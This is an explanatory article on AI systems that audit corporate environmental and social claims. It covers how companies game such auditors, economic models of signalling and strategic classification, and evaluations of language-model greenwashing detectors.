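# AI auditors of corporate environmental and social claims, and how audited companies game them

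## What an AI audit of a corporate claim is

In an AI audit of a corporate claim, an AI system judges whether the evidence supports an impact claim, which is a statement a company makes about its effect on the environment or on people. An impact claim might be a published emissions total, a "deforestation-free" label on coffee, or a statement that none of the company's suppliers employs children. The system is called an AI auditor, whether it decides alone or assists a human. The audited party is the company, supplier, project developer or land user whose claim or conduct is checked. Some AI auditors read annual reports, while others compare supplier records with each other or search satellite images for methane plumes and newly cleared forest.

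Companies publish most impact claims under the heading of ESG, short for environmental, social and governance. Governance covers how a company runs itself, including its board, pay and controls against bribery. Investors want this information because pollution, labour abuse and bad management can cost them money, and some also want to avoid financing harm. Their interest gives companies a reason to exaggerate how well they perform. Greenwashing means making a company look environmentally better than it is, through false, vague or selective claims.

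The extent of greenwashing is hard to establish. RepRisk, a firm that sells data on corporate misconduct, linked 1,594 companies to greenwashing in the year to June 2026, 28% more than the year before (Wright, *RepRisk reports 28% rise in greenwashing risk*, 2026). But this count rises when journalists and campaigners look harder, as well as when companies behave worse. In November 2026, a US appeals court ruling on California's disclosure laws found no proof in the record before it that companies which discuss climate change routinely mislead people, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

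### One claim, from the meter to the investor

A hypothetical food manufacturer announces, "we cut Scope 1 emissions by 20%." Accountants sort a company's greenhouse gas emissions into three Scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, here the gas in its ovens and the diesel in its trucks. Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, including the farms that grow the wheat, the trucks of outside hauliers and the waste that customers throw away.

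Scope 3 emissions are usually far larger. Tincello (2026), in *AI Eases Climate Reporting, but Human Oversight Remains*, cites a report from EcoVadis, a company that rates suppliers, in which emissions from upstream supply chains averaged 27 times those from companies' own operations. So the manufacturer's claim could be accurate and still cover only a small part of the company's effect on the climate.

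Most factories calculate the carbon dioxide from the gas they burn instead of measuring it at the chimney. Staff take the quantity of gas from the meter or the bill and multiply it by an emission factor, which for natural gas is roughly 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (MMBtu). A site that burned a million MMBtu in a year would therefore claim about 53,000 tonnes. The gas bill is a proxy, which is something an auditor can observe and scores in place of the conduct it is meant to assess. It is a good proxy because chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a given quantity of gas releases when it burns. The proxies for refrigerant leaking out of a cold store are much weaker.

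Companies already use AI at this first stage. Tincello describes companies handing much of their climate reporting to AI agents, which gather figures from internal systems and chase suppliers for the missing ones. The data-storage maker Western Digital ran a pilot in which an agent from the startup Sluicebox managed the emails to suppliers. By the company's account, the share of measured data from its biggest suppliers tripled, and collection took four weeks instead of about six months. These are gains in coverage and speed, but an agent that sends emails is badly placed to check whether the suppliers' numbers are right.

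Next the sustainability team adds up the figures from each site, picks a year to compare with, and writes the claim, often with help from a language model. The report then goes to an assurance provider, usually an accounting firm, for an independent opinion. There are two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the provider asks managers questions, looks for unusual changes in the numbers and makes a modest set of checks, then states that nothing came to its attention to suggest a material error. Reasonable assurance is closer to a financial audit. The provider does much more work, such as testing the company's controls and tracing a sample of totals back to meters and invoices, and gives a positive opinion that the figures are fairly stated. Assurance teams can also use AI to read documents and pick out anomalies. Under ISSA 5000, a global assurance standard that applies from mid-December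 2026, they will also have to ask how a client's AI produced its numbers.

A rating agency then combines the report with questionnaire answers and news coverage to produce an ESG rating, a score meant to let investors compare companies. Software does much of the reading. Finally, a fund manager looks at the score, or runs a language model on the report itself, and decides whether to buy the shares.

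Each handover between the gas meter and the investor offers a chance for gaming, which means changing what the auditor sees without a matching change in the conduct being judged. The manufacturer could leave a site out of the total, compare against a year when emissions were unusually high, or pay for assurance on its best figure alone. It could also reword the report to suit whatever software will score it. Gaming overlaps with greenwashing, which misleads an audience, but gaming is aimed at the auditor. A company with a decent record is still gaming if it pads its report with phrases that a scoring system rewards, even if every phrase is accurate. Some of these moves take much more money or effort than others, and an auditor can use that difference when choosing evidence.

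### Clear, consistent, true

When people say an AI system "checks" a claim, they may mean any of three things, and a system that does one well may be useless for the others.

The auditor first checks whether the claim is clear. "We cut Scope 1 emissions by 20%" leaves out the starting year. It could refer to total emissions or to emissions per tonne of biscuits, and it could cover every site or only the European ones. The auditor can find these gaps from the text alone. This check has to come first because a phrase like "climate-friendly snacks" has no definite meaning to test.

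Suppose the company fills the gaps and says that total emissions from all its sites fell from 100,000 tonnes in 2020 to 80,000 in 2025. The claim is now clear and the arithmetic works, so a system that checked only the sentence would accept the 20% cut. An auditor can then check the claim against other records, such as fuel bills, earlier reports, production figures and filings with regulators. Suppose those records show that in 2023 the company sold a bakery that had emitted 15,000 tonnes in 2020. Emissions from the sites it kept fell from 85,000 tonnes to 80,000, a cut of just under 6%. The rest of the reported cut came from the sale, and the bakery is still emitting under its new owner. For this reason, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard most companies follow, requires companies to recalculate the starting year's emissions after a significant sale.

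Checking whether the claim is true is harder than checking whether the records agree, because records can agree and all be wrong. If one faulty meter feeds the bill, the spreadsheet and the report, comparing the three will not reveal the error. To find it, the auditor needs evidence from outside the company's control, such as an unannounced visit or a measurement from the air. The two kinds of check overlap, though, because some documents also come from outside the company. A gas supplier has its own reasons to count correctly, so agreement with its delivery record is stronger evidence than agreement with another of the company's spreadsheets.

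### Who runs AI auditors

Asset managers use language models to pull targets and totals from company reports. RepRisk, which sells data to investors, combines machine screening of news and other public sources with human analysts. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, uses an AI system to search online advertisements for likely breaches of advertising rules, and has used it to find airlines' green claims. The large accounting firms have built AI into their audit software, and teams working on emissions reports can use the same tools.

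Companies can also use AI to audit their own claims. In November 2026 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte launched Green Claim Navigator, which it sells to companies for this purpose. *Deloitte Launches New Solution to Help Companies Avoid Greenwashing* (Segal, 2026) reports that the software compares every sustainability claim on a company's websites, reports, packaging and marketing with the rules of particular jurisdictions. It then recommends rewrites, and it also tracks changes in regulation and enforcement.

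A company can use such software honestly. If it has been printing "climate neutral" on its boxes without evidence, it may learn of the problem and stop. But the features Segal lists mostly check whether a claim is clear and legally permissible, so another company could keep rewording a weak claim until the warnings disappear. Both companies' text would then pass, and a regulator screening it with a similar tool could not tell which company had evidence for its claims. The more widely companies use such software, the less an outsider can infer about their conduct from text that passes.

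Deloitte, which sells the tool, is an assurance firm, so companies can buy the same expertise that is used to judge their claims. Its Swiss assurance leader presented the product as a source of confidence for boards. This does not mean the tool is bad, but Segal's article describes its features without reporting any test results, so it is unclear how often the software misses a misleading claim or flags a sound one.

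### The rules behind the demand

Much of the demand for these tools comes from law, which has been moving in two directions. The European Union has tightened its rules on what companies may tell consumers. Directive 2024/825 became binding on 27 September 2026 (CMS, *Recent publication of Directive 2024/825 on empowering consumers for the green transition*, 2024). It targets misleading labels such as "eco-friendly", which the EU Transition Pathways page *Directive (EU) 2024/825 empowering consumer green transition* gives as an example of greenwashing. Companies now need evidence of strong environmental performance to use such generic terms, and promises about the future need public, verifiable commitments and a realistic plan. The directive covers only what businesses tell consumers, so it would apply to the manufacturer's 20% claim on a cereal box but not in a report written for shareholders.

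A second law, the Green Claims Directive, was meant to settle how companies must substantiate environmental claims and who verifies them. The European Commission proposed it in March 2023. In June 2025, during negotiations, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the next round of talks never took place, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*. The proposal then stalled for over a year. On 4 November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) included a plan to withdraw proposals that lacked enough support, and the Austrian business chamber WKÖ (2026) welcomed the definitive withdrawal of this one. This leaves companies barred from making unfounded claims but without a clear way to prove that a claim is true, as Gros (2026) had already described in August in *Brussels has a one-legged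 plan to fight greenwashing*.

The EU has meanwhile cut back its reporting rules, so there will be fewer reports to check. Under the Omnibus I Directive, in force since March 2026, the duty to publish a sustainability report narrows to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees, according to the European Parliament's summary. Some companies already reporting under the older scope must continue through financial years that start in 2026, unless their governments exempt them. Independent assurance remains compulsory, but the directive dropped the planned step up to reasonable assurance, according to Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive published*. Human auditors will therefore still give only limited assurance, which is a fairly light check.

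Elsewhere, the common template comes from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), an independent body that writes disclosure standards for investors. Tincello reports that by July 2026, 35 countries and other jurisdictions had agreed to adopt its standards and 11 more planned to. Some make the standards mandatory for certain companies and others leave them voluntary, so companies in an adopting jurisdiction don't necessarily have to comply.

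In the United States the most important rule is a state law, California's SB 253. It applies to US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to *Corporate Disclosure of Climate Data* from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which administers the law. The court estimated that this covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026. The statute requires limited assurance from the start, but CARB accepts reports without it in this first round. CARB's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026) says that companies that were not collecting the data by December 2024, and had no plans to, could send a letter saying so. The first filings will therefore probably mix assured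 figures, unassured figures and letters, and an AI auditor should not count a missing number as evasion.

The day before that deadline, the federal appeals court for the western states let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand but held that the Scope 3 requirement, which was to start in 2027, probably violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. According to Morrison Foerster, the court noted that companies can collect Scope 3 figures from suppliers or estimate them from industry averages and other proxies, and it thought neither method accurate enough to justify requiring companies to disclose them. EcoVadis's figures give that view some support, since only 4% of the more than 56,000 companies it assessed reported using primary data from suppliers to calculate their Scope 3 emissions.

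The ruling is preliminary. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a lower court must still decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of the statute, and if it cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could also be invalidated.

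## Choosing evidence that is costly to fake

The designer of an AI audit has to decide early which evidence the system will score. For the food manufacturer that announced a 20% cut, it could be the wording of the report, the fuel bills, readings from the company's own meters, or measurements that a third party takes from outside the site. All of these might track the company's emissions reasonably well today, but some would stop once the company learned that its score depended on them. A better AI model can't do much to repair an audit built on that kind of evidence.

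### What makes a signal informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence studied the problem in hiring, where an employer wants to tell able applicants from less able ones before taking them on. The employer can't see ability but can see education, which applicants choose to acquire by spending money, time and effort. Spence called a characteristic that people can change in this way a signal. A signal separates the two groups only if the less able must spend more to acquire it. If everyone must spend the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

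In Spence's numerical example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and pay 1 for each unit of education. Able workers are worth 2 and pay half as much per unit. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers won't get that much education if it costs them more than the extra 1 in wages, so the minimum must be above 1 unit. Able workers will get it if it costs them less than 1, so the minimum must be below 2 units, and any minimum between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly.

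Education stops working as a signal when its cost no longer depends on ability, because then no requirement the employer sets can admit one group and keep out the other. A lower cost alone doesn't ruin the signal, because if education became a hundred times cheaper for both groups, the employer could require a hundred times as much. The signal also fails if there is a limit to how much anyone can supply, as there is to how polished a sustainability report can be.

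Raising the bar doesn't always help either. Moving it from 1.1 units to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and costs the able ones more. So an auditor should look for evidence that is expensive to fake but cheap for an honest company to supply. A genuine gas bill is a good example, since the company gets one anyway.

Language models may make text less reliable as evidence. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, studied companies that exaggerate their use of AI. They argue that a sophisticated corporate story now costs nearly the same to produce whether or not the company has the capability it describes.

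The best measurements of this effect come from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short coding jobs. Before language models spread, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26. Afterwards, employers paid far less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

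*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site after it launched a one-click writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake, rose by 22%. The study found no change in overall hiring or wages over the following months, so the losses in Galdin and Silbert's simulation remain a prediction.

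Companies may also have more reason than freelancers to be truthful. Spence's model covers people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas a large company publishes a report every year and investors can sue it.

### Goodhart's law, stated precisely

A measure can remain good after it becomes a target, contrary to the usual statement of Goodhart's law. For example, a factory's gas bill would still be a good measure of the carbon dioxide from its ovens even if a regulator began to tax it, provided the factory couldn't tamper with the meter or switch to another fuel.

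The link between a proxy and real conduct is estimated from past data, collected when companies had little to gain from altering the proxy. Once a reward depends on the proxy, companies will improve it in the cheapest way available. The proxy stays reliable only if the cheapest way is to improve their conduct. Otherwise it becomes a worse measure of conduct, and the cheaper the alternative, the worse it gets.

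*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If schools admitted children on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The paper models the problem as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can pay to change the features it uses. The Contestant does so only if the change costs less than acceptance is worth. The Jury's goal is to classify Contestants correctly based on what they were like before any changes.

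For a broad class of costs, the auditor's best rule depends only on how expensive a company's features are to attain. The auditor ranks companies by that expense, sets a cut-off, and raises it by the amount a company would pay to pass. Suppose passing an audit is worth $10 million, and a company that truly meets the standard has features that would cost $30 million to build from nothing. The auditor should set the cut-off at $40 million, so that closing the gap is worth the money only for companies that start above $30 million.

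As a result, deserving companies near the line also have to do some gaming to pass. Perez‐Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, reached a similar result for tests whose inputs can be faked. The best test sets a stricter standard than the real one and relies on compliant parties to inflate their results to meet it. It also passes some non-compliant parties so that they have less reason to cheat, which a regulator would have trouble explaining to the public.

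Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can change the number of words with almost no effort, but removing the link defeats the purpose of the spam. Their rule, which accounted for how hard each feature is to change, beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of that difficulty were partly wrong. However, the gaming was simulated, and real spammers might find tactics that the researchers hadn't accounted for.

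Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a close approximation to the best rule is NP-hard for arbitrary costs, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a locally best rule, meaning one that no small change would improve. Keeping the rule secret isn't a dependable alternative, because outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts.

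Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, show how a model trained on clean data becomes biased when the people it scores manipulate their inputs. As a partial remedy, a designer who knows what manipulation costs can predict how people would alter their inputs in response to each candidate set of weights, and judge the weights on those altered inputs. An AI auditor's accuracy on last year's reports is therefore a poor guide to its future accuracy, and the designer should test it on the reports that companies would write if they knew how it worked.

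### Rewarding real improvement

An auditor could avoid gaming by scoring only what a company can't change, such as its industry or founding year, but the score would then give companies no reason to cut emissions. Spence called such fixed characteristics indices.

Hardt and colleagues' game has the opposite limitation, because it treats every change as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a scoring rule can make people choose useful effort over faking. Their example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, but the same numbers apply equally well to a factory.

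Suppose that spending $1 million on cutting emissions improves the factory's score by 2 points on fuel records and 2 points on an outside measurement. Spending the same amount on doctoring the fuel records adds 3 points on the records and none on the measurement, and spending it on fooling the measurement adds 3 points there and none on the records. If the auditor scores only one measure, faking it earns 3 points and cutting emissions earns 2. If the auditor adds the two scores together, cutting emissions earns 4 points, while faking still earns only 3. To match the honest result on both measures by faking, the factory would have to spend two thirds of a million dollars on each, or about $1.33 million in all.

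Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a rule can get a company to put all its effort into an action if and only if no mix of other actions does at least as well on every measure with less effort. When some rule works, a weighted sum of the measures works too, leaving aside rules that punish better results.

Suppose a score for the report's text replaces the fuel records, and $1 million of rewriting buys 100 points. The faker can match the honest company by spending $0.02 million on text and $0.67 million on fooling the measurement. The total of $0.69 million is less than $1 million, so no choice of weights makes honest abatement the better option. The text score adds almost nothing to the cost of faking. Two measures also fail if tampering with one shared meter improves both, so the auditor needs measures that are each costly to fake and must be faked separately.

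Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that everyone knows the rule and always wants a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers people who only want to pass and may not fully understand the rule. Most audited companies are closer to this second case.

### The cost of checking and the cost of faking

So far the auditor has had to accept the evidence as it arrives. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies an investor who can pay to check. The investor funds a firm's project, and only the firm knows how well it did unless the investor pays for an audit, which is never wrong. If the audits can't be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits only if the firm says it can't pay.

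Only claims that would save the firm money therefore trigger an audit. For emissions, this suggests spending most of the checking budget on favourable claims. A company that reports a rise in emissions has less reason to lie, although it might be hiding a bigger rise.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better still, because the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest with fewer actual audits. Harsher punishments for lying allow audits to be rarer, and if there were no limit to the punishment, audits could become almost arbitrarily rare.

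*Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) analyses contracts in which everyone can see the result but one side can fake it. Under the best contract that leaves no reason to fake, payments stay flat across the lowest results and then rise by less than one for one, so rewards should respond weakly to anything that can be faked. By the same logic, a bonus of $30 for each tonne of emissions cut is safe if faking a tonne costs $40, but unsafe if it costs $5. A pass mark is riskier, because a company just short of the mark could win the whole prize by faking one tonne.

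### An illustrative example

A made-up example shows how the cost of faking, the chance of detection and the penalty interact. Suppose passing an audit is worth $10 million to a company and cutting emissions enough to pass honestly costs $8 million, so an honest pass yields a net $2 million. If the auditor catches the company faking, the company loses $20 million, including the $10 million benefit of passing as well as fines, legal fees and lost customers.

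Faking yields $10 million, minus the cost of the fake, minus $20 million times the chance of detection. To deter the company, this must come to no more than $2 million. Rearranging gives:

minimum chance of detection = (cost of honest abatement − cost of faking) ÷ total loss if caught

If the audit scores text that the company can rewrite for $0.05 million, the chance of detection must be at least 7.95 ÷ 20, or about 40%. If the audit relies on an independent measurement that would cost $6 million to fake, 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, is enough. The table shows how the required chance of detection changes with the penalty.

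| Total loss if caught | Detection needed if faking costs $0.05 million | Detection needed if faking costs $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | No rate is high enough | 40% |
| $10 million | About 80% | 20% |
| $20 million | About 40% | 10% |
| $40 million | About 20% | 5% |

The top row could describe a company that keeps most of the benefit because the fake is discovered years later. Rewriting the text would then earn the company $4.95 million even if the auditor caught the fake every time.

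Regulators can't simply raise the penalty and check less, because a company can't pay more than it has, and many small suppliers have little to lose. If an auditor sometimes accuses honest companies, a higher penalty also makes honesty less attractive.

The dirtiest companies are harder to deter from faking. A company that would have to spend $12 million on abatement is better off failing the audit and getting nothing than passing honestly. To deter it, the expected gain from faking must be no more than zero. If getting caught means a $20 million loss, the required chance of detection therefore rises to about 50% for the text and 20% for the measurement.

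### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below is a judgement about what a company would have to do, and whose help it would need, to fake the evidence convincingly. It isn't based on measured prices.

| Evidence | Cost of faking | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Report text | Very low. The company rewrites it. | What the company claims, and whether the claim is clear |
| Company documents | Low to moderate. Staff must forge records that agree with each other, and may need an outsider's help. | Whether the claim matches the records |
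| Company-run sensors | Moderate. Someone must tamper with a device or its data. | What happened at one point in the plant, if the data are intact |
| Outside measurement | High. The company must change what is physically there or avoid the observer. | What was detectable at that place and time |

The evidence that is hardest to fake tends to prove only a small part of a claim. An aircraft might measure the methane over a site on one afternoon, but that doesn't show the site's total emissions for the year or the ages of its workers. A company's report can cover all of this but proves little of it. An auditor will therefore need the report to establish exactly what the company claims, documents to connect the claim to particular sites and months, and a few expensive measurements where a false figure would matter most.

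Generative AI has reduced the work of faking evidence most for text and documents, because software can produce the words, numbers and images they contain. A single invoice was never very hard to forge, but forging three years of invoices, delivery notes and emails that all agreed with each other took much more work, and perhaps accomplices. A language model can write the whole set and check it for contradictions before the auditor sees it.

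In the illustrative example, AI's effect on costs may matter more for documents than for text, which was already cheap. If AI cut the cost of a convincing text from $1 million to $50,000, the required chance of detection would rise from 35% to about 40%. If it cut the cost of a set of forged documents from $4 million to $500,000, the required chance would rise from 20% to about 38%. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by getting records directly from whoever issued them, such as the gas supplier.

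AI can also invent plausible sensor readings. If the readings pass through the company's own spreadsheet before reaching the auditor, they are about as easy to fake as any other company document. Emissions measurements taken by an outside party are harder to fake because software can't change how much gas is in the air, though a company may still be able to emit when nobody is measuring.

Two recent studies try to check companies' claims against records that are harder to fake. Wen and Guo compared what Chinese companies said about AI with their patents, hiring, research spending and computing equipment. Their system, which also analysed images and video, scored 17 percentage points higher than the best text-only system on a standard measure of accuracy. Part of that lead may come from how they identified suspected exaggerators in their data. They looked for companies that talked a lot about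 AI but invested little in it, which favoured a system that had investment data.

Bose and Bouraoui (2026), in *The Price of Greenwashing*, predicted the emissions of US companies from financial data such as size, profitability and capital spending, then looked for companies that reported much less. Faking a company's accounts to fit a false emissions figure would be risky and expensive. But a company that really is cleaner than its competitors will also report less than the model predicts, so a gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove greenwashing alone. The same problem affects their finding that companies with large gaps later had lower market valuations, which they interpret as investors punishing deception.

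### When cheap evidence still helps

Evidence that is easy to fake can still be useful if the company faces a large penalty for lying. A sentence is as easy to write in a signed legal filing as in a brochure, but a lie in the filing can cost the company far more. In the illustrative example, that higher penalty could move the company from the top row of the first table to the bottom row, where a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter fakery even for text.

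Companies seem to choose their words more carefully in binding documents. Wen and Guo describe companies that use cautious language about AI in binding annual reports and bolder language in promotional videos and on social media. Legal liability may also matter more than reputation. Bose and Bouraoui's review cites a 2005 study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, which found that companies' market losses after environmental violations come almost entirely from legal penalties. An AI auditor could therefore give more weight to a statement in a legal filing than to the same statement on a website, and treat discrepancies between filings and websites as a warning sign.

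Liability works only on statements specific enough to be false, which excludes claims like "we care deeply about our forests." It also does little to prevent omissions. Bose and Bouraoui note in their review that the threat of an audit often leads companies to disclose selectively instead of lying outright. Evidence that is easy to fake is therefore more useful when the law specifies what a company must report.

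Random checks can also make evidence that is easy to fake useful. Suppose a company writes that its staff visited 200 suppliers last year, and the auditor phones ten of them, chosen at random. If the company invented half of the visits, the chance that all ten calls reach suppliers it really visited is less than one in a thousand. If it invented only ten visits, the auditor would catch it about 41% of the time. That would still be just enough to deter the company in the example, if being caught in a single invented visit cost it the full $20 million.

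## Scoring sustainability reports with language models

A sustainability report is weak evidence of what a company did, but auditors still have to read it to find out what the company claims. The EU's reporting standards contain roughly 1,700 requirements, according to *SARA* (Hillebrand, 2026). Only some apply to any one company, but for each one that does, an auditor must find the relevant passages and judge whether they satisfy it. People still do most of this by hand and start again with every new draft.

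### From the PDF to a verdict

Suppose the food manufacturer prints "we cut Scope 1 emissions by 20%" in large type on page 4 of its report. A table on page 87 gives the totals as 100,000 tonnes in 2020 and 80,000 in 2025, and a note on page 112 gives the emissions of the bakery the company sold in 2023. A careful reader would see from these that most of the cut came from the sale. An AI auditor that reads reports tries to do the same in five steps.

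Scoring a report begins with extracting its text. Reports mix prose with tables, charts and footnotes, and a parser that misreads a table's columns could attach a figure to the wrong year. *EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a greenwashing detector that uses one program to extract the text and tables from every page and a vision model to read the charts from an image of the page. Even a number copied correctly may be hard to interpret. *Scope3Trace* (2026) lists incomplete disclosure and inconsistent boundaries among the lasting problems with emissions data, so two companies' totals may cover different things.

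Next the auditor looks for claims. A keyword search for "Scope 1" would find the sentence on page 4 but miss "our ovens are a fifth cleaner". Researchers later turned to ClimateBERT, a language model given extra training on climate news, research abstracts and company reports. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies and found that such specialised models often beat general ones by only a little. Recognising climate passages is now close to a solved problem, and even keyword lists do surprisingly well. Deciding whether a commitment is specific or vague is much harder, partly because the people who label the examples disagree with each other. The distinction matters because an auditor that dismisses the 20% claim as a slogan won't check it. *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection* (Braun, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trains models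 to tell specific commitments from vague ones.

The auditor then retrieves evidence, typically by cutting the report into short passages, turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picking the passages closest to the claim. ChatReport, a 2023 system, used this kind of retrieval to answer questions about a company's report. EmeraldMind's text search uses passages of a little under 200 words and keeps the best eight. The emissions table would almost certainly be among them, but the note about the bakery might not, because it is mainly about a sale. Hillebrand's system, an add-in for Microsoft Word, first predicts which topics a passage covers, then compares each requirement only with passages on the right topic. This makes the matching faster and more accurate, with less computation. But the topic filter could miss the bakery note by classifying it under acquisitions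 and disposals.

A language model then compares the evidence with the claim. In the claim-checking task in *ESGPT* (2026), the model must use only the evidence supplied and choose one of four answers: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is disputed, or isn't enough to decide. If the model sees only the table, "supports" is the correct answer, since 80,000 is 20% less than 100,000. The mistake happened earlier, when the search missed the note. The model can also misread a target as a result or invent a figure. *ESG-Bench* (2026) measures how often models invent answers to questions about long ESG reports.

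Finally, the auditor gives a verdict or a score, or abstains. A score for the whole report can hide a misleading headline, because one such headline among 200 sound sentences barely changes the average. An LLM judge may also respond to style. Researchers have tested this risk on companies' answers to the climate questionnaire run by the non-profit CDP. Abstaining avoids false accusations but leaves more work for people. In Hillebrand's system, a human auditor reviews the passages and the predicted verdict. This helps if the passages are the right ones, but a reviewer who sees only the table would probably also approve the 20%.

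### The missing answer key

To measure an AI auditor's accuracy, researchers need claims already known to be true or misleading. Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing. Most of the studies they reviewed therefore test systems on related tasks, such as judging whether a passage is about climate or sounds vague. A system could do well on these tasks without ever having identified a misleading claim.

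Many of these tests also use datasets with equal numbers of each kind of example, which makes the systems look more accurate than they would be in practice. Suppose an auditor correctly classifies 90% of misleading claims and 90% of sound ones. If half the claims in a test are misleading, 90% of the claims it flags will be misleading. But if it reads 1,000 claims of which only 50 are misleading, it will catch 45 and wrongly flag 95 sound ones, so about two thirds of its flags will be wrong.

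Findings by regulators and courts would make better labels, but there aren't many. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's financial market regulators, surveyed 29 national authorities for its *Final Report on Greenwashing* (2024). Only five had taken or begun enforcement action over greenwashing by companies that issue shares or bonds, and only two had done so against fund managers. ESMA explains that regulators often settle problems informally, and that unclear legal definitions make violations hard to establish. The absence of regulatory action against a company is therefore poor evidence that its claims are sound.

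### Penalties as the test

In *DeepGreen*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to use China's records of environmental penalties to check their system's results. They ran the system on 9,369 annual reports that 3,123 listed companies published between 2021 and 2023. A 2021 rule helped by giving environmental information a fixed place in these reports.

DeepGreen splits that section into words and uses a language model to pick out the ones related to the environment. The model then classifies each sentence containing such a word as describing either a real improvement or only a symbolic gesture. The text score is the share of these mentions classified as real, so a company with 30 real mentions and 10 symbolic ones scores 0.75. The manufacturer's sentence about its 20% cut would probably be classified as real and raise the company's score, regardless of the bakery.

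To check the model's judgements, Xu and colleagues had students with a background in finance label random samples, including sets of 500 mentions for the real-or-symbolic decision. When the model could look up supporting material, it scored about 90% on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Giving it longer extracts from the report instead hardly helped, and made its most confident answers less reliable. The students' labels served as the correct answers, so the result shows that the model classifies text much as they do. That is useful, but the test can't show whether the companies' claims were true, because the students didn't know what had happened at the factories.

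DeepGreen flags a company only when its text score is above the industry average and its environmental rating, from the Chinese rating provider Huazheng, is below average. A company that publishes nothing but slogans gets a text score of zero, so DeepGreen can never flag it, even though Xu and colleagues themselves describe a score near zero as a sign of greenwashing.

Companies that DeepGreen flagged were more likely to receive an environmental penalty, by about 6 to 7 percentage points in most versions of the analysis. In the simplest version, the figures imply that authorities penalised about 57% of flagged companies in a given year and 50% of the rest. DeepGreen flagged 23% of the reports, and these accounted for about 25% of the penalised cases. A regulator that picked 23% of the reports at random would expect to find 23% of the penalised cases, so the flag is barely better than chance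 for choosing which companies to inspect.

Xu and colleagues interpret the link as causal and recommend the flag as an early warning, but there are other explanations. If Huazheng lowers a company's rating after a penalty, part of the link is circular, and the result doesn't show how much the text adds to the rating. Penalties are also an imperfect test of greenwashing, since an authority can fine a company for dumping waste even if every sentence in its annual report is accurate.

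### Accusations as the test

Kaoukis and colleagues used public accusations instead. Their main innovation is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as items joined by labelled links. One link might connect the food manufacturer to an emissions figure, stored with its value, unit and year. The graph holds 53,748 items from 37 company reports, nearly half of them performance figures. It stores targets and results as different types of item, so the model is less likely to confuse a promised cut with one that has happened.

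To check a claim, the system starts at the company and searches up to three links away, but only for the types of item that the claim mentions. It keeps the three closest matches of each type and the links leading to them, so a person can see where the evidence came from. For the 20% claim, it would look for emissions figures and probably skip the bakery, because the claim doesn't mention any facility.

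The system then labels the claim as greenwashing or not, or abstains. Kaoukis and colleagues compared a language model working from memory with versions that used text passages, the graph, or both. In the combined version, another model chose the better of the two explanations. The table gives results for prompts that included worked examples.

| Evidence | 51 published cases: share answered | 51 published cases: accuracy when it answered | 620 generated claims: share answered | 620 generated claims: accuracy when it answered |
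|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 100% | 20% | 94% |
| Text passages | 76% | 77% | 70% | 85% |
| Knowledge graph | 76% | 90% | 61% | 88% |
| Both | 76% | 92% | 75% | 84% |

With evidence, the model answered far more often but somewhat less accurately. The combined version gave a correct verdict on 63% of the 620 generated claims, while calling every claim "not greenwashing" would have been right for 64%. This comparison is a little unfair, because a person can at least use the model's abstentions to see where to look, but it shows why Calamai and colleagues complain that so few studies report simple baselines.

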